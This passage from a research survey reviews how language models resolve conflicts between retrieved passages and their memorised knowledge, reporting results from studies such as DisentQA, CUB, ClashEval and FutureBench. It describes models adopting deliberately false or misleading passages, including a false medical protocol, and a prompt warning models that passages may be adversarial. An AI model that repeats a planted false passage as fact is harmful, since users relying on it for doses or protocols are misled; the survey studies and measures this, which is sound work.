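| Stricter check, and no TriviaQA passages | 52% | 69% |

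The figures show how often the model gave the altered passage's answer. TriviaQA's passages come from a search system, and many contain the answer's words without supporting the answer. Leaving TriviaQA out of training gave the best result, even though the test used altered TriviaQA passages. This result and the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw during instruction tuning are both good evidence that careless pairing of passages and answers teaches models to ignore the text.

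Training on false statements could also leave those statements in the model's memory. Li, Rawat and colleagues checked for this by asking the training questions again without the passages. PaLM 540B gave the false answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before training, so it had learned to follow passages without learning the false statements.

### Giving both answers

When a model gives only one answer, the user can't see any conflict between the passage and the model's memory. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. For a passage in which Freddie Highmore is the first person on the moon, the model gave "Freddie Highmore" from the passage and "Neil Armstrong" from memory.

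The training examples were similar to KAFT's. They included original, altered, empty and random passages. For the empty and random ones, the passage answer should be "unanswerable". The memory answer was always the original correct answer. The table compares versions of T5 with 11 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct passage answer, original | Correct passage answer, altered | Recognises a random passage |
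| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer, original passages only | 79.3% | 66.8% | – |
| One answer, all kinds of passage | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| Two answers, all kinds except altered | 80.2% | 64.6% | 35.6% |
| Two answers, all kinds of passage | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

How well the model followed altered passages depended on the mixture of passages used in training, not on whether it was asked for a second answer. When training included no altered passages, the model even failed to identify most random passages as irrelevant to the question, and usually gave its answer from memory twice.

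The memory answer is useful as a warning but isn't an independent record of what the model has memorized. It was correct 31.1% of the time with no passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original, although the model's memory was the same in each case. With the original passage, the model could repeat its passage answer as its memory answer. With an altered one, other details probably helped it recall the fact. Sometimes the false name from the altered passage appeared in both answers, as when the model twice named Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis.

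Much of the "memory" also came from the extra training. When the model had no passage and the answer to a question had not appeared in the training set, its memory answer was right only 7.4% of the time. Neeman and colleagues conclude that the model strongly tends to repeat answers from that training.

### Preference and reinforcement training

Later methods train on whole replies. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Each prompt contains a passage with a false fact. The better reply reasons from the passage to its false answer, and the worse reply, which the paper calls "stubborn", reasons from the real facts to the true answer. The pairs can therefore teach a model how to reason from a passage as well as which answer to give.

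In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. To create practice questions for this training, *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) starts with simple facts and has GPT-4o write a question and a passage about each one. Some passages state the answer directly, some require reasoning, and some contain inconsistent information that the model being trained has to sort through. The method also makes counterfactual versions of all three kinds of passage.

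Both methods reward a false answer if the passage supports it. This is appropriate for teaching a model to follow the passage, but training only on such cases would not teach it to keep a correct memory when the passage is irrelevant. Training still needs KAFT's irrelevant passages or something like them.

### A comparison on three kinds of passage

In most of these studies, the researchers chose their own tests. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on the same questions, using up to nine models, from GPT-2 XL to Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A. The passages support the right answer, conflict with it or with the model's memory, or are irrelevant. When a passage is supporting or conflicting, a model scores a point for giving the passage's answer. When it is irrelevant, the model scores a point for giving the same answer as it did without a passage,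 right or wrong.

The questions come from three sources. CounterFact has single artificial sentences, such as a false statement of someone's citizenship. NQ has real Wikipedia passages. Its conflicting passages have the answer replaced with a different one, and its irrelevant passages are other paragraphs from the same article. DRUID has real claims and evidence from the web, and the model has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient.

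Command A's results on CounterFact show why all three kinds of passage matter. It followed 100% of the conflicting sentences, but it kept its own answer only 4.1% of the time when the sentence was irrelevant. A test with only conflicting sentences would have made it look perfectly faithful.

The next table gives the average change in percentage points that each method made, calculated from the scores for individual models. Not every method works with every model, so each average covers between four and nine models.

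| Method | Conflicting, CounterFact | Conflicting, NQ | Supporting, NQ | Irrelevant, NQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 12 prompts | +43 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Fine-tuning similar to KAFT | +22 | +2 | −1 | +6 |
| Removing memory heads | +35 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Removing context heads | −19 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| COIECD | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACD | −36 | −5 | −3 | +17 |
| Several agents | −17 | −8 | −5 | +24 |

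Methods that produce large gains on artificial conflicts produce almost none on Wikipedia passages. Removing memory heads, the method from Jin and colleagues, added 35 points on the artificial conflicts in CounterFact and nothing on the Wikipedia passages in NQ. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the starting prompt explains some of the difference. The CounterFact prompt was just a sentence to complete, while the NQ prompt already contained instructions and worked examples. A better prompt alone brought most models close to 100% on the CounterFact conflicts, so several methods may mainly have been correcting a bad prompt. On NQ, searching through 12 prompts did not change three models' scores.

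On the NQ conflicts, fine-tuning improved all five models that had not been instruction-tuned, by between 2.5 and 21 points, but two of the three instruction-tuned models lost more than 12 points. Hagström and colleagues trained and tested on different question sets, whereas DisentQA used the same question set and the same kind of substitution for training and testing. DisentQA's 18-point gain is therefore probably a better guide to how much training can help on familiar material than to how much it will help on a company's own documents.

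The gains on irrelevant passages are more reliable. ACD, a decoding method designed for them, improved every model on NQ by at least 13 points, but it usually made the model less likely to follow a conflicting passage. The method with several agents had a similar trade-off. One copy of the model classifies the passage as relevant or irrelevant, and another checks whether the answer follows it. On CounterFact, the first copy often labeled a statement irrelevant because it contradicted the model's memory, despite instructions to ignore that memory.

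Fine-tuning lowered the average score on DRUID's realistic conflicts by 19 points. Removing memory heads raised it by 8 points, but nearly all of that gain came from two small models that also became worse at recognising supporting evidence. The correct verdict on these conflicts is often that the evidence is insufficient, so a method can score well by making the model give that verdict more often. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, removing context heads raised the score on conflicts from 57.1% to 81.4%, even though it should make the model follow the evidence less. It also cut the score on supporting evidence from 87.8% to 3.1%.

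Clear prompts are the safest of these methods, since they gave most of the benefit on artificial conflicts and rarely did much harm elsewhere. A developer whose search system often returns irrelevant pages could reasonably choose ACD instead. But Hagström and colleagues point out that developers seldom know in advance what kind of passage a search will return, and none of the seven methods improved results on every kind.

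## When the passage is wrong

Most of the training methods described above reward a model for giving the passage's answer, whether or not that answer is true. In May 2024, Google's search summaries included advice to add glue to pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread that the search had retrieved. A test of context faithfulness would have marked the advice as correct because it matched the thread.

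### Two standards of correctness

A test can require a model to answer from the passage or to give the true answer. If the passage is accurate, the same answer meets both standards. If the passage names London as the capital of Poland, the first standard requires "London" and the second requires "Warsaw".

| Reply | Judged by the text | Judged by the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London | Right | Wrong |
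| Warsaw | Wrong | Right |
| The text says London, but the capital is Warsaw | Right | Right |

The last reply passes both tests only if the marking accepts an answer in two parts.

FaithEval scores answers against the passage, so it would count "London" as correct. FutureBench, the collection of dated questions described earlier, scores answers against the truth, even when the prompt tells the model to put the passage first.

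One model can be more faithful to its documents than another but less accurate, because a false document can support every claim in a false reply. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of documents that contradict each other and measured both accuracy and faithfulness, the share of a reply's claims that the documents support. On questions where some documents contained misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.9% for faithfulness and 38.6% for accuracy, while GPT-5 scored 83.2% and 61.5%.

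Whether a model should repeat a passage's errors depends on the task. A user who wants a translation or a summary of a contract needs to know what the text says, including its errors. But if the user asks for the maximum dose of a drug, they want the true figure, even if the document gives a different one.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies a less obvious case, in which language models grade answers against a reference answer in the prompt. The reference may contradict the answer the model would give from memory. A grader should normally apply the reference anyway, but any error in it then leads to wrong grades.

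A false passage can interfere with a model's answer even when the task requires only memory. In *Task Matters*, passages that contradicted the model's memory lowered scores on such tasks, though less plausible passages lowered them less.

### How far to trust each source

Suppose a user wants the truth, and the passage and the model's memory disagree. Let p be the share of questions on which the passage is right, and m the share on which memory is right. If their errors are independent, only the passage is right with probability p(1 − m), and only memory is right with probability m(1 − p). When exactly one of them is right,

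chance that it is the passage = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + m(1 − p)]

If the passage is right 80% of the time and the model's memory 95%, only the passage is right in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases, and only memory is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. When exactly one is right, the chance that it is the passage is 4/23, or about 17%. Although the passage is usually accurate, most of its disagreements with memory come from errors in the passage.

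| Passage right | Memory right | Only passage right | Only memory right | Chance that the passage is the right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 95% | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 72% | 2% | 97% |

The last row is like a question about recent events. On the *FutureBench* questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the six models were right only 1.3% to 10.0% of the time without a passage. If a model's memory is right 10% of the time, a passage that is right 20% of the time would still be more reliable.

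These figures are rough. The models could decline to answer, so when they do answer from memory, they may be right more than 10% of the time. Errors in the passage and in the model's memory may also not be independent. If a web page repeats a mistake from the training text, the passage and the model's memory will agree on a false answer, and no conflict will reveal it. An average of 95% can also hide large differences between topics such as capitals and drug doses.

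### Small errors, large errors and firm memories

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how models of that time chose between a document and their memory. GPT-4o wrote more than 1,200 questions from documents about six subjects: drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. The researchers then put errors of different sizes in the documents. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They also made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places, for example changing "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

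The table shows the models' replies when their own answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Kept its own answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave another answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
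| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

When only the document was right, the models gave its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better than GPT-4o at rejecting false documents without being noticeably worse at accepting true ones.

Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine, which was 30 mg, and answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when the document gave that figure, but it also accepted a false figure of 45 mg, an error that a reader could easily miss too. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

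Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer the model gave without a document. For every ten-point rise in that probability, adoption of the document's answer fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject. GPT-4 also followed documents more when instructed to adhere strictly to them than when instructed to use its own judgment.

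### Telling a model to check the passage

*FutureBench* (November 2026) tested whether asking a model to check the passage before answering is an effective safeguard. It ran the test on all 3,629 questions and used the no-context probe to see what each model already knew. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length for each question. One supports the true answer, one supports a false answer, and one doesn't contain enough information to answer.

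The main comparison is between two prompts. Baseline tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if the two conflict. Verify tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer mainly from the passage or decline. The table shows the results for events before the cutoffs.

| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, Baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
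| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

Verify made every model worse with both kinds of passage. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra without a passage. It gave the same answer under Baseline with a false passage that named Julian Castro, but answered Castro under Verify. Of the questions to which GPT-5.1 gave new false answers under Verify, it had answered 92% correctly under Baseline. For o4-mini, the share was 72%.

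When the passages were true, the models lost correct answers mostly by declining to answer. For example, when asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini declined to answer from the true passage about the America First Caucus but accepted the false passage's answer, "Freedom First Caucus." Some of the true passages may have been unclear, because the automatic check confirmed only that they contained the answer, not that they supported it.

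It seems fair to count these false answers as errors. Although the Verify prompt told the models to rely mainly on the passage, it also let them use their knowledge to detect obvious contradictions, and decline to answer if the passage was unreliable. o4-mini still gave the false answer to 82% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. Checking for relevance and consistency does little against a fluent false passage, and coherent passages had already persuaded models in earlier tests.

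On questions from after the cutoffs, the models could seldom check a claim against memory, and they adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers even under Baseline. Verify reduced the rate on these questions for three of the six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 71.6% to 60.9%. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.1 Mini, and raised o4-mini's rate from 80.5% to 94.2%. The rates fell mainly because the models declined to answer more often. Of the 247 questions on which Claude stopped giving the false answer, it declined 243 and answered four correctly. It also declined more often when the passage was true, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

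The researchers tried other prompts on the 902 most recent questions to separate the effect of checking from that of putting the passage first. A prompt that told models to prefer the passage, without asking for a check, raised adoption of false answers above Baseline in all five models tested. Adoption was lower under Verify than under this prompt, so checking may help a little. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 90.7% under Baseline, 96.7% with passage priority alone and 79.2% under Verify; for o4-mini, they were 82.3%, 97.3% and 95.6%. The prompts also differ in other wording, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two instructions.

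A prompt named Adversarial-Aware worked much better on events before the cutoffs. It warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflict. Depending on the model, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with false ones. Accuracy on true passages differed from Baseline by less than one point.

The prompt can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers. The prompt could also do harm when a fact has changed since training, because it tells the model to prefer its outdated answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the replies. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 judgments, but no person checked them. Rates may differ for models newer than the six tested here.

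### Weighing the sources by confidence

Always following memory and always following the passage each work only in some settings. Pham Van and Tran show this by scoring a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. If passages are right 90% of the time, always following them scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If passages are right 25% of the time, the average falls to −0.5. Always following a memory that is right 70% of the time would score 0.4 in both settings. Someone who knew how reliable the passages were could choose the better rule for each setting, scoring 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

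A model's confidence can help decide, for each question, whether to use its remembered answer or the one it gives with the document. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version on their altered documents, comparing the average token probability of the model's answer with and without the document and using the answer with the higher value. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Models are nearly always confident when they can read an answer from a document, so it worked better to rank each probability among others from the same condition, with or without the document, and compare the ranks, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. Randomly replacing answers with remembered ones gave 57.5%, so the confidence scores were useful. But with the ranking method, Llama 3 rejected a correct document in favor of its own wrong answer 18.8% of the time, up from 2.1%.

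In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested each question with both a true and a false passage. Some of the false passages were real Reddit posts containing mistakes. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of the questions about these posts correctly without a passage, but 12.5% when the prompt included the false post and told it to use the passage. When a different prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and put it after the question, accuracy was 79.0% with false passages and 91.5% with true ones.

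The next table gives average accuracy over all six question sets, with true and false passages counting equally.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to use the passage | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Keep the remembered answer if confidence is high enough | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| Warn the model and let it choose | 68.9% | 55.7% |
| Have it reason in writing about both answers | 69.5% | 53.5% |
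| Train it on such reasoning | – | 62.4% |

GPT-4o mini did best when it judged the sources itself, while the smaller Llama did better with a fixed confidence threshold until it was trained. In one example, the untrained Llama correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then followed a false passage and answered "Philadelphia". Huang and colleagues trained the model by having it write arguments for both the right and the wrong source, then teaching it to prefer the argument for the right one.

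It is convenient to test with equal numbers of true and false passages, but a company's documents may be nearly all accurate. Pham Van and Tran's method therefore lets the user specify how often the passages are right. The model writes down relevant facts from memory in six separate runs. Facts that recur are more likely to be knowledge than guesses, and a small network estimates how likely each one is to be true. The model then reads the passage with these facts and reports what each source says. Finally, a classifier estimates the chance that each possible answer is right.

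The classifier learned from data in which 25% of passages were right. If the user expects a different share, π, the method adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the passage:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose the classifier gives the passage's answer a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user expects 80% of passages to be right, the odds increase by a factor of 4 / (1/3) = 12, to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The system gives an answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, so with this change it would accept an answer it would otherwise reject.

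AdaCAD's adjustment of context-aware decoding can't make this choice, because the difference it measures was about the same whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. On questions about Wikidata facts, where 25% of the passages were right, the new method scored 45.3 points (correct answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) with Qwen3.5 35B, and the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5.

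The method did worse on housing-law questions, 60% of which Qwen answered wrongly from memory. It scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the passage. Its probabilities also transferred poorly to altered documents from *ClashEval*, where it gave answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were. A developer using the method would need to check a sample of documents to estimate how often the documents are right, and might also need to retrain the classifier.

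### Telling the user about the conflict

A model can report the conflict instead of choosing a source, much as DisentQA does with its paired answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argued that a model should also recognise the conflict and identify the disputed information, so that the user can decide. When asked whether a passage conflicted with its memorised information, GPT-3.5 detected only 14% of conflicts, or 64% when it reasoned step by step. When asked for an answer from each source, it got both right 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% with a specially designed one.

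In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models mention a conflict without being asked. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage, then added a document arguing for a wrong answer.

In the multiple-choice tests, only about a third of replies mentioned the conflict. Those replies were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned the conflict and followed the document anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning by default, so a user may never see the warning.

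Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks. In one, a patient with a stab wound to the chest has fluid pressing on the heart and needs a doctor to drain the sac around it. The false document recommends draining the chest cavity instead. In the low-stakes version, the user asks for help with personal study notes, and in the high-stakes version, the user asks for an update to an emergency department's protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse high-stakes requests, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. Only these two models complied less often when the stakes were high.

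A correction lets the user continue with the task. A refusal at least keeps the false claim out of the protocol, and it is more useful if the model offers to write an accurate version. The model can't do either if it doesn't detect the error. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This comparison is partly circular, because the same five models rated the documents' plausibility, and a model is unlikely to flag a document it finds plausible. Still, the result means that a user can't assume a document is right because the model gave no warning.
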